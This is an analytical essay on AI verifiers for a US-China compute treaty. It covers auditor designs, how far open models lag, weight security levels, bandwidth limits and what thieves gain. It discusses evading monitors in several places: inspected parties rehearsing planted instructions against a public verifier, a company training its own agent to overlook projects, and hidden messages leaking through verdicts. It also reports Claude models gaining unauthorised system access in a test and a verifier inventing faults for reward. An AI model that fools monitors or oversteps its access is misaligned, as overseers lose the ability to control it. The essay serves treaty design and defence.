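The auditor-in-a-box design includes three features that affect rehearsal. One is that the plan lists several interchangeable models, and the machine picks one at run time using a source of randomness that both sides trust. A planted instruction that works on one model often fails on another, so the cheat has to find an instruction that works on all of them.

Suppose the plan lists five models and a disguise fools four of them. The cheat has an 80% chance of getting through one inspection, but only about an 11% chance of getting through ten if the machine picks a new random model each time. If the disguise fools all five, the cheat gets through every time, and it can test this beforehand because all five are public. Models trained on similar data may well share blind spots. The parties could instead run all five at every inspection and investigate whenever any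 of them flags a problem. That would catch the first disguise at the first inspection, but it would raise more false alarms.

A better use of variety would be to recheck old records with open-weight models released since, though the design doesn't include this. Cankaya's hashes prevent the inspected party from rewriting those records, and a cheat can't test its deception against a model that nobody has released yet.

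The design's second feature is a private filter that each side places in front of the shared model to detect planted instructions. Neither side can inspect the other's filter, and each filter may only read the data and return a very small amount of information. A state that wants to cheat can't test its planted instructions against a filter it has never seen, and if it is caught, it will have difficulty explaining why they were there.

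A secret filter is the most effective reply to prompt injection, but it loses some of the advantages of a public model. The filter is worth stealing because a state could use it to practise getting past inspection, and the inspected party must let a program it can't examine read its most sensitive files. A simple filter wouldn't recognise well-disguised research, and a filter able to do so would be a capable secret verifier, which would bring back the original problem of theft.

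The third feature is an appeals process for false alarms. The accused party has a set time to supply evidence, which the machine examines inside the TEE. The party might correct a typing error that set off the alarm, or propose a second question whose answer would show, for example, that the name of a public figure in its files is an internal name for a product. A public log records successful and failed appeals, so that others can see if a party keeps trying different excuses until one is accepted.

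Appeals affect rehearsal only indirectly. If false alarms are easy to clear up, the parties can set the verifier to flag activity more readily, which makes a disguise less likely to succeed. But a state can also practise its appeals in private, and those attempts would never appear in the log. The developers believe that the process can settle almost any dispute, since an innocent party will always want to produce the evidence that clears it. That is plausible for a company and its customer, but a government might prefer to stay under suspicion rather than reveal evidence about a military programme.

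Together, these features would make crude manipulation risky. They would do less to stop a patient state from disguising its research well, and no one has tested them against a determined opponent.

### How far public models trail the frontier

The other objection is that public models are less capable than the systems they would have to judge. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the United States refused to rely on a Chinese model such as Kimi, the verifier's lag would roughly double,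 from three months to six.

The gap changes with every release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that at its launch in October the model beat GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on another Artificial Analysis index, and that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January.

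A general index may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put the gap at four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the result from private tests is probably the better guide to how a model would handle unfamiliar records.

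The gap is also wider in some skills that a verifier would need. One is cybersecurity, because an auditor reading an opponent's code has to detect anything hidden in it. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared the leading closed models with GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, had found that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, whereas previous open models had been six to ten months behind.

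Part of the cybersecurity gap is deliberate. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot reduced the model's hacking data before releasing the weights. That is sensible for a model anyone can download, and other developers may do the same as their models improve. But a verifier needs some of a saboteur's knowledge to recognise sabotage. Public models could therefore improve overall but remain weak in the subjects where a treaty most needs a capable verifier.

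All these figures compare open models with proprietary ones that the public can use. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An inspected company could search for disguises with its best private model and test them on a copy of the public verifier, so the lag makes rehearsal more dangerous. But an agreement that slowed training at the frontier would shorten the lag if it let open-weight developers catch up. A lag of a few months probably matters little for comparing logs with a declaration.

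### Using the inspected company's own AI

A company's own model has no such lag, and it is already on the premises. AI Frontiers proposes that the United States and China send human inspectors into each other's leading AI companies, where they could enter the buildings and read code, work logs and internal messages. To cover this much material, the inspectors might direct the company's AI agents, or trusted AIs from outside, to search for possible violations "for further review".

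Using the company's agents avoids the theft problem almost entirely, because the weights stay where they are and there is no shared copy for a rival to take. The agents may also know the company's systems better than an outside model could. That would help with questions that are hard for lack of information rather than intelligence, such as how a particular data centre divides its computing between projects.

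But the company under suspicion trained the model searching for evidence against it. It could swap in a different model for the inspection, or it could train the real one to overlook certain projects.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a technology that can help with the swap. It checks that a company trained and ran a secret model as declared, without showing the customer the weights. The company records cryptographic commitments as it trains and runs the model, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) on its premises replays blocks of the calculation to check that they match the commitments. A purely mathematical proof, by contrast, can add as much as 15 minutes for a single token from a model with 13 billion parameters.

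Neither method shows that the declared model is honest. A model that its maker has trained to ignore one project will pass every test of identity, because it is the declared model. Inspectors could plant a few fake violations to see whether the agent reports them, but the agent might report them all and still fail to report the real one. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* suggests that a public model could examine a private one inside a sealed environment, though the public model would then be assessing a more capable system whose maker had time to prepare it for the examination.

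The AI Frontiers proposal can tolerate a dishonest agent better than the auditor in a box could, because people make the final judgement. Inspectors can themselves check any suspicious training run the agent reports, but they learn very little if it reports nothing. They could reasonably use a company's own AI to find leads, as long as they never treated a lack of leads as evidence of compliance and had people or an outside model search a random sample of the same files.

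## The case for a strong verifier under heavy guard

A verifier at or near the frontier would avoid the two main weaknesses of a public one. It would lag little, if at all, behind the models a cheat could use, and if its weights were secret, the cheat would have no copy to practise on. But such a model would be well worth stealing, so the two governments would have to guard it at least as carefully as a leading company guards its best unreleased model. Nobody has published a full argument for this approach, but most parts of the argument appear in work on AI auditing and on the security of model weights.

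### Weighing a theft against a missed violation

A missed violation could do more harm than a theft. A state that secretly trains a much stronger model might gain a lasting lead, whereas a stolen verifier loses value as newer models overtake it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On that estimate, stealing an American verifier would usually save a Chinese thief a year at most.

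A simple inequality shows what the comparison depends on. If stealing a weak verifier does no harm, a strong one is the better choice when

c × (m₁ − m₂) × V > t × L

where c is the chance that a party cheats, m₁ and m₂ are the chances that the weak and the strong verifier miss the violation, V is the cost of a missed violation, t is the chance that someone steals the strong verifier, and L is the cost of that theft.

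Suppose the chance of cheating is 20%, the weak verifier would miss half of violations, and the strong one would miss a fifth. If a missed violation does five times as much harm as a theft, the strong verifier is worth having as long as the chance of theft is below 30%. If the two are equally harmful, the chance of theft has to be below 6%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

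A strong verifier may also deter cheating, which would strengthen the case for it. But the quantities in the inequality affect one another. A thief can rehearse violations against the stolen copy, which makes later ones harder to detect. And if the treaty exists to stop a state from acquiring a model as strong as the verifier, stealing the verifier gives that state what the treaty forbids, and L comes close to V. The argument is therefore strongest when both states have models near the frontier, and much weaker when the verifier is far ahead of anything one of them has.

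### An auditor that both sides hire

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* briefly describes a verifier with wide powers of investigation. Two organisations, A and B, jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer about A. The auditor reviews all of A's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then writes a report for both sides, giving its conclusions and stating how satisfied it is that it had proper access and that nobody tried to distort its findings. Afterwards, A's data is wiped from the auditor's servers.

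This work takes much more judgement than comparing a log with a declaration. The auditor has to form hypotheses about what A might be doing and look for evidence that would distinguish between them. It also has to notice when A has staged the evidence. Forethought suggests that developers start with a prototype that tries to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one.

Forethought considers the technology difficult because the most useful versions may need to be very reliable. It proposes legal, financial and supply-chain audits as early uses. A government that manipulates the data it hands over would be much harder to audit. The design protects one party's secrets from the other, but Forethought does not discuss what would happen if someone stole the auditor.

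In Forethought's design, A's data goes to the auditor, so A never needs a copy of the weights. That would make theft harder, but a state may refuse to send its research records to a site outside its control. If the auditor has to run where the data is kept, its weights are on or near the premises of the party with the best reason to copy them.

Someone would also have to supply the model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety but also to maintain export controls, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An American company that takes this view would be reluctant to place a frontier model where Chinese engineers could get near it, and China would have its own reasons to distrust an American model.

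The two sides could instead train an auditor together, perhaps with each side's AI systems checking the other's contribution, and then hold its weights in joint custody. This is speculative, since either side might subtly sabotage the training. The auditor might still be good enough, because each government only has to prefer a doubtful auditor to no agreement.

But joint training would create another risk of theft, because each side would have to contribute some of its best training methods. These are easier to steal than weights, since an engineer could memorize some of them. In a talk called *Security* (2025), Thiergart, who co-wrote the proposal for an evaluations bot, points out that a valuable training secret can be just a couple of lines of code.

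### Models that companies already keep to themselves

AI companies already have models that they do not release to the public. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 outside the company, and that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Thieves already want such models, and a verifier made from one would be another copy to steal.

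The extra copy adds proportionally more risk when the company guards its other copies well. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance each year of taking the model from the company and a separate 5% chance of taking it from the verification site. The verifier then raises the total chance of theft from 10% to 14.5%. If the company cuts its own risk to 1%, the verifier raises the total from 1% to about 6%. So the argument that companies already run this risk gets weaker as their security improves.

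A verifier should be easier to isolate than a commercial product. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) assumes that companies need their models to be constantly available online, which limits how far they can isolate them. A verifier has no customers, so it can run in one building with no internet connection and take a day to answer if necessary.

The verifier also needs a smaller building than a company training new models would. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo recommended in 2025 that the US government first build small secure sites that could run finished models but not do pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of making one. A full-scale secure data centre would cost tens of billions of dollars. A verifier that only reads and judges could use one of the small sites.

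### The five security levels

RAND's scale grades protection by the attackers that a system should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND developed the scale from published sources and interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. RAND also listed ways to steal weights. It included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely to emerge, or if several experts reported cases that were not public.

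Nevo, who led that research, reproduces the list of 38 entries in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software. Seven involve physical access, from a planted device to an armed break-in and a military takeover. Five work through people, for example by bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired.

A verifier that answers only yes or no would be nearly immune to some of these routes, including distillation. But it would be more exposed than a company's model to those involving people and physical access, because a rival's officials would have a legitimate reason to be on site. The list dates from 2024 and does not identify the most likely route, but defenders of a shared verifier would have to close all of them.

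In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have some SL4 measures, and that others were much further behind. Nevo wrote that year that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined operation by a top state.

Anthropic's August 2026 assessment suggests that this is still true. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the security of model weights among the measures for blocking harm by a misaligned model, and has an appendix on who might steal them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, the appendix states that Anthropic's current protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer is secure against those attackers.

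Anthropic expects defending against theft to get harder. New computing sites add to the area it must protect, and attackers benefit from better models faster than defenders do. Companies are also closing the easier ways to get at a model's abilities, by checking customers more strictly and making distillation harder, which makes theft more attractive by comparison. A strict output limit on a verifier would likewise make theft more attractive to anyone who wanted its abilities.

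### What SL5 would require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, is the most detailed plan for reaching the top level. Its writers belong to a non-profit task force, and security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed without necessarily endorsing the result. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

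Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and can draw on access that their state has built up over decades. To withstand such an attacker, they would have a company do the following.

- Cut the whole network for developing and running its most sensitive models off from every outside network.
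- Keep the weights in smaller "Weight Enclaves" inside that network, each in a single building, where the computers run only software that the company has tested and signed.
- Put a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave.
- Shield rooms and equipment against eavesdropping on their radio emissions, ban wireless devices, and fit entrances that stop one person from following another in.
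- Admit people without an escort only if they have passed the most intensive vetting, and never let one of them work alone.
- Use AI chips that keep the weights encrypted outside the chip, prove which code they run, and resist physical tampering.

Some of this is beyond current technology. Makers of commercial AI chips don't design them to resist physical attacks, and new security features take years to reach a finished chip. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

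The plan assumes that one organisation owns the model and can keep its enemies out. A shared verifier would break that assumption. Staff from the inspected state could hardly pass the other state's vetting. If the verifier had to work close to data in two countries, each copy would need its own enclave, and the weights would have to travel between them on encrypted drives.

The rules on incoming material would also be hard to apply to a verifier. Thiergart and colleagues would isolate all outside data until software and human reviewers had checked it for hidden attacks on the model. Everything a verifier reads is outside data, and it comes from the party with the strongest motive to attack. One reason for using an AI is to spare the inspected party from showing its secrets to people, so software would have to do the checking alone. Thiergart and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably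 detect such attacks by a sophisticated adversary.

Timing is also a problem. Scher and Thiergart expected AI review of sensitive data to become possible by late 2028, so a capable verifier may well exist before there is a building secure enough to hold it.

### Company policies that tie security to capability

A frontier company's safety policy usually sets capability thresholds and specifies the protection a model needs once it crosses one. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the early versions, Anthropic said it would pause if a model was about to cross a threshold before the required protection was ready. A strong verifier would fit easily into this scheme, because the two governments could test it as a company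 tests any model and then look up the protection it needs.

AI companies often promised only modest protection. Nevo found in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

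Anthropic loosened the link in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It kept its commitment to the ASL-3 standard, which covers criminal groups and corporate spies. But SL4, which is meant to stop state-level thieves, became a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promised to meet it alone. It also dropped the language that implied a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's reasoning was that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also said that standards as high as SL5 were not currently possible.

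Anthropic also argued that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if crossing it triggers very expensive protection. Two governments sharing a verifier would have the same incentive if a high score obliged them to build an SL5 site before inspections could start. They might tune their tests to produce a lower score.

Anthropic's change log (2026) lists three more versions by the end of May. None of the changes it describes restores a unilateral commitment to SL4. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and version 3.2 let the trust that oversees the company request outside reviews of its risk reports. In April, Anthropic also said it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects, which Williams and Freund describe as aimed at unprecedented levels of security.

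An older entry in the log matters more for a shared verifier. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the set of attackers that ASL-3 must stop, excluding sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. Engineers whom a rival government sends to a joint verification site would now be excluded, so using ASL-3 as the site's standard would give no assurance against the people most likely to attempt a theft.

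In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he said that no incident had prompted the delay. This shows that a company in a close race will give up some time for better security, but six weeks is short compared with the years that SL5 needs.

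### Intrusions and leaks in 2026

In October 2026, AI agents belonging to the security start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems through other companies' software in under 12 hours, as Abdullahi reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on The Washington Post. Anthropic said no model weights, source code or user conversations were compromised. It had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, blocked the agents the same day, and thought Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security.

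The defences around the weights may never have been tested in this case, since the agents were in systems for office administration, sales and personnel. But a spy could use the information in those systems to choose whom to bribe or threaten, and a treaty organisation would have such systems too.

In April 2026, contractors who label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a vendor's platform to get a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They could reach that model for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, although Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never accessed the weights. An inspected party with similar access to a verifier could rehearse against it for two weeks without stealing the weights.

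Simple mistakes can also undo isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards for a test, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The test environment, which belonged to another company, was misconfigured, so the models could reach the internet. A strong verifier would probably also be able to hack, and if a similar mistake connected it to a network, it might do damage outside the site.

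Companies also struggle to guard against trusted staff. Thiergart recalled that a Google engineer had taken more than 500 documents about chip design, although many people regard Google as a leader in security.

None of the incidents at Anthropic led to a reported theft of weights. That is mildly reassuring, but a state that had copied a model's weights would try to hide it.

### Limits on outgoing data

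The most promising protection for a strong verifier depends on the size of its weights. RAND noted in 2024 that the weights of frontier models took up terabytes and would keep growing, which makes them harder to copy unnoticed. If a physical device limits how fast data can leave the building, a thief who controls every computer inside still has to send the weights out through that device. The time this takes is the size of the weights divided by the permitted rate.

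A verifier that gives 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts a day sends out 365,000 bits a year, or about 46 kilobytes. At that rate, sending out one terabyte (eight trillion bits) would take about 22 million years. That time depends heavily on what else the verifier is allowed to send.

| What leaves the building | Data per year | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-bit verdicts a day | 46 kilobytes | 22 million years |
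| The same verdicts, each with a 64-byte digital signature | 23 megabytes | 43,000 years |
| 1,000 written reports a day of 3,000 bytes each | 1.1 gigabytes | 900 years |
| A commercial service sending a million tokens a second, at four bytes each | 126 terabytes | 3 days |

The table treats every outgoing byte as stolen data, which overstates the danger, since most of the bytes would have to be genuine verdicts or reports. Even under that assumption, the two governments could let the verifier explain its findings at some length and still keep the weights in. A company that serves the public can't set its overall limit nearly as low, although it can put tighter limits around the machines that hold the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists outgoing bandwidth limits as one of the company's ten controls. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted them, so outsiders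 can't tell how complete the limits are.

Thiergart and colleagues rely on such limits as the last barrier, which should hold even if nobody notices the attack. They want the limits built into hardware so that an intruder can't raise them by changing software. All outgoing traffic, including alarms and maintenance messages, has to pass through the same device, or the calculation is invalid. The method also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

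That assumption suits a strong verifier better than a tiny one. The 4,000-byte program in Kütt and Glaser's warhead device could leak out in 32 days at 1,000 bits a day, though nobody would bother to steal it. A thief could shrink a large model by storing its weights less precisely, but even a model cut to a quarter of its size would take more than five million years to leak out at the rate of the bare verdicts.

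A limit on outgoing data would also hinder a verifier that tried to copy itself out, which Thiergart and colleagues count as a form of insider threat. Their first draft has no measures specifically for misaligned models, but many of its defences against states would also work against such models.

### What a data limit does not stop

Small secrets could still leak through the verdicts. A hidden message that replaced a year's verdicts could hold about 7,500 words, enough to describe a training method or the layout of a rival's data centre. A 256-bit encryption key would take about six hours to send. The limit therefore protects the verifier's weights much better than it protects the inspected party's secrets, and the operators still have to make sure that the verdicts are genuine.

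A thief may also avoid the cable altogether, since a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. Thiergart and colleagues allow large transfers to leave an enclave on encrypted drives, and a verifier would need such a transfer whenever a new version arrived or a second site opened. Each transfer gives a thief an opportunity that the outgoing limit does not prevent.

Insiders are the hardest threat to guard against, because the people who maintain the limiting device can presumably also replace it. Companies try to prevent this by requiring two people for sensitive work. A shared site could pair one person from each government, which might work better than pairing two colleagues, because each would have a strong reason to report the other. But this would do little to stop a third country that had recruited both, or a host government willing to overpower the foreign guard.

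Locks and staff will not hold for long if the host state sends in soldiers, so the chips themselves would then have to protect the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest hardware that can erase sensitive data when it detects tampering. This could keep the weights from the host, but it would leave the site without a verifier until the other government delivered a new copy. The host could therefore trigger the erasure deliberately to gain a few weeks without inspections.

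## What a thief would gain from a stolen verifier

How much protection a verifier needs depends partly on how badly someone wants to steal it. Apart from rehearsal, a thief could run a stolen verifier as a general model, use it to train other models, or study it to learn how its makers built it. These uses would appeal to different thieves and stay valuable for different lengths of time.

### Measuring the lead in months

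Running the verifier helps a thief only if it is better than the thief's own best model. A rough measure of the advantage is

months of lead = 12 × (V − T) / g

where V is the verifier's score on a general index of ability, T is the score of the thief's best model, and g is the number of points the frontier gains in a year. If the result is zero or less, the thief gains nothing from general use.

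The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is suitable for this. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had the record score, 174.

Suppose, for illustration, that the verifier scores 170 and the thief's best model scores 163. If scores rise 14 points a year, the thief gains six months (12 × 7 / 14).

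That lead shrinks because the stolen copy stays the same while the thief's own models improve. If those models also gain 14 points a year, half the lead is gone after three months and all of it after six. Slow vetting also shrinks the lead. If the two governments spend three months examining the verifier before they use it, the thief will have reached 166.5 by the time it goes into service, leaving a lead of only three months. If the thief's models gain only seven points a year, the original seven-point gap would last a full year.

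The formula can easily be wrong by several months. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models at 8 points. The formula converts that to a lag of about seven months, but Epoch AI directly measured a lag of four months. One reason for the difference is that the frontier was moving faster than its long-run trend, rising nearly seven points between December 2025 and April 2026, a rate of about 18 points a year.

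The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 and Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, a score of 157.3. That gap is equivalent to a lead of a little over four months. But each score has a 90% interval about five or six points wide, and at the extreme ends of those intervals the lead could be anywhere from zero to more than nine months.

A single index also hides differences between skills. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A thief who wanted one of those 12 skills would have had no reason to steal Fable 5. On other skills, the gap can be wider than average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models are about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The index also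 leaves out what a model costs to run, and outsiders can't score models that companies keep private, so T may be higher than it looks.

### Three kinds of thief

The table applies the formula to a verifier that scores 170. The thieves' scores are again illustrative.

| Thief | Own best model | Months of lead | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party with its own frontier models | 174 | None | Enough to run the verifier and train successors |
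| A lagging state | 166 | About 3.5 | Enough to run many copies, but every chip used for this is unavailable for training |
| A criminal group | 166 | About 3.5 | Perhaps enough to run one copy on rented chips |

A party with its own frontier models would gain nothing from running a verifier that is slightly worse than those models. It might still steal one to practice evading it, or to learn how its rival builds models.

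How much a lagging state would gain depends on how far behind it is. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Seven months is about eight points, which gives the 166 in the table. The verifier is about three and a half months behind the record, so a state that trailed by four months would gain about two weeks, and one that trailed by 14 months would gain more than ten months.

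A criminal group can download the best open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese, so it starts from about the same score as the lagging state. It would probably care most about hacking, where open models trail by six to seven months. Its stolen copy would become obsolete as soon as someone published an equally good open model.

The thieves differ much more in computing power. A verifier the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 30 chips like Nvidia's H100 to hold a single copy in memory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who harvested passwords with ten rented cloud servers. Renting thirty AI chips would cost far more, but a successful extortion gang could probably afford it. A group that can't run the largest open models can't run a stolen verifier of the same size, so its best option would be to sell the copy.

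Training a model takes far more computing than running one. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Thirty chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, would take about 15 years to do that many. A criminal group would therefore have little use for anything it could learn from the verifier about building large models.

A lagging state can train large models, but it may be short of chips. Running a thousand copies of the verifier would take 30,000 chips. Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot had illegally obtained access to advanced American chips. A state short of chips might gain more from using the stolen verifier to improve its own models than from running it for every purpose.

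### How a judge can train a performer

One way to improve a model is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a judge scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge only has to recognise good work, which is often easier than doing the task. Many people can check a finished crossword they could not have solved. But the model must sometimes succeed on its own, or there will be nothing to reward.

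In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a trained verifier in this way to teach a model to write mathematical proofs. Developers had previously rewarded models for correct final answers. That doesn't work for proofs, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to check.

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model attempt proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
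2. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematicians'.
3. They realised that the verifier could earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the faults. They therefore trained a second judge to check whether the faults were real, and added its opinion to the reward. By this judge's measure, the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.
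4. They made a copy of the verifier and trained it to write proofs, using the verifier's scores as the main reward.

The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Its reward, provided that it kept to the required format, was

R = 0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof and R_Z measures how accurately the writer assessed it. A writer that produces a proof worth 0.5 and gives a fully accurate account of its faults earns 0.62. If it claims that the same proof is perfect, it earns at most 0.50. So the writer does best by finding and fixing its own errors.

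As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to spot. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times, used further checks to confirm any faults it found, and retrained it on the results. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked the proofs. For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 attempts, each checked 64 times, then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The verifier was only partly responsible for these results, since the researchers also had a strong model to start from and a great deal of computing power.

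### Whether a narrow judge is worth stealing

A verifier can be valuable to a thief even if its abilities are narrow. Someone who stole DeepSeek's narrow verifier, for example, would have gained the mathematicians' judgement without hiring them, and could have gone straight to training a proof writer.

A treaty verifier would usually be less useful than the DeepSeek verifier for training another model, because it judges compliance rather than quality. The DeepSeek verifier scores proofs for correctness, which is what a mathematician wants. An AI developer wants training methods that work, but a verifier that can recognise a forbidden method may be unable to tell whether it works. A model trained to write code that the verifier flags would learn to produce code that looks like forbidden research, and much of it would be useless.

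A thief could use the stolen verifier to train a model to make forbidden work look permitted, letting the thief rehearse evasion automatically. This would be valuable to a state that planned to cheat, but worth little to anyone else.

The evaluations bot that Scher and Thiergart suggested is more worrying because it would measure how capable a rival's model is. If it could reliably grade answers to difficult questions about weapons or hacking, a thief could use those grades to train a model in the same subjects. The two governments could reduce this danger by keeping the verifier that judges compliance separate from the model that grades dangerous abilities.

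A stolen verifier also becomes less useful as training goes on. The model being trained gradually learns to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly rewards, so the DeepSeek researchers had to keep retraining theirs. A thief would have to do the same with the stolen copy, which takes experts or a good automatic process. A thief with either could build a verifier from scratch, since DeepSeek published its method. The theft would save time, but how much depends on how rare the expertise is.

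AI companies want models that can judge answers well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek used fraudulent accounts to have Claude grade answers against written criteria, as the judge in reinforcement learning. Anthropic later reported that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had used Claude to judge its models' outputs and score training data, and that the electronics company Xiaomi had used it to judge answers. Claude is a strong general model, however, and a narrow treaty verifier might not attract the same interest.

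### Copying a model through its answers

Those companies were distilling Claude, not taking its weights, and in 2026 this practice caused a serious dispute between the United States and China.

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

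The US government joined in during July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions. Reuters quoted an analyst who thought Chinese retaliation could wreck both the planned AI dialogue and the meeting between Trump and Xi, but the meeting went ahead in September.

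Many experts doubted the charge, citing a lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have set a world record, because Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Epoch AI dates Fable 5 to 9 June and K3 to 16 July, 37 days apart. That is still very short for training a frontier model from scratch, but Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the final stages of training, which take much less computing.

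In September, Anthropic published a longer account in which it named seven Chinese companies. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. It also said that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, shown them Claude's answers, and saved some of the exchanges for training. Most of those requests went to Anthropic's Opus models, so the account supports the general accusation against Moonshot much better than the specific claim that K3 came from Fable 5.

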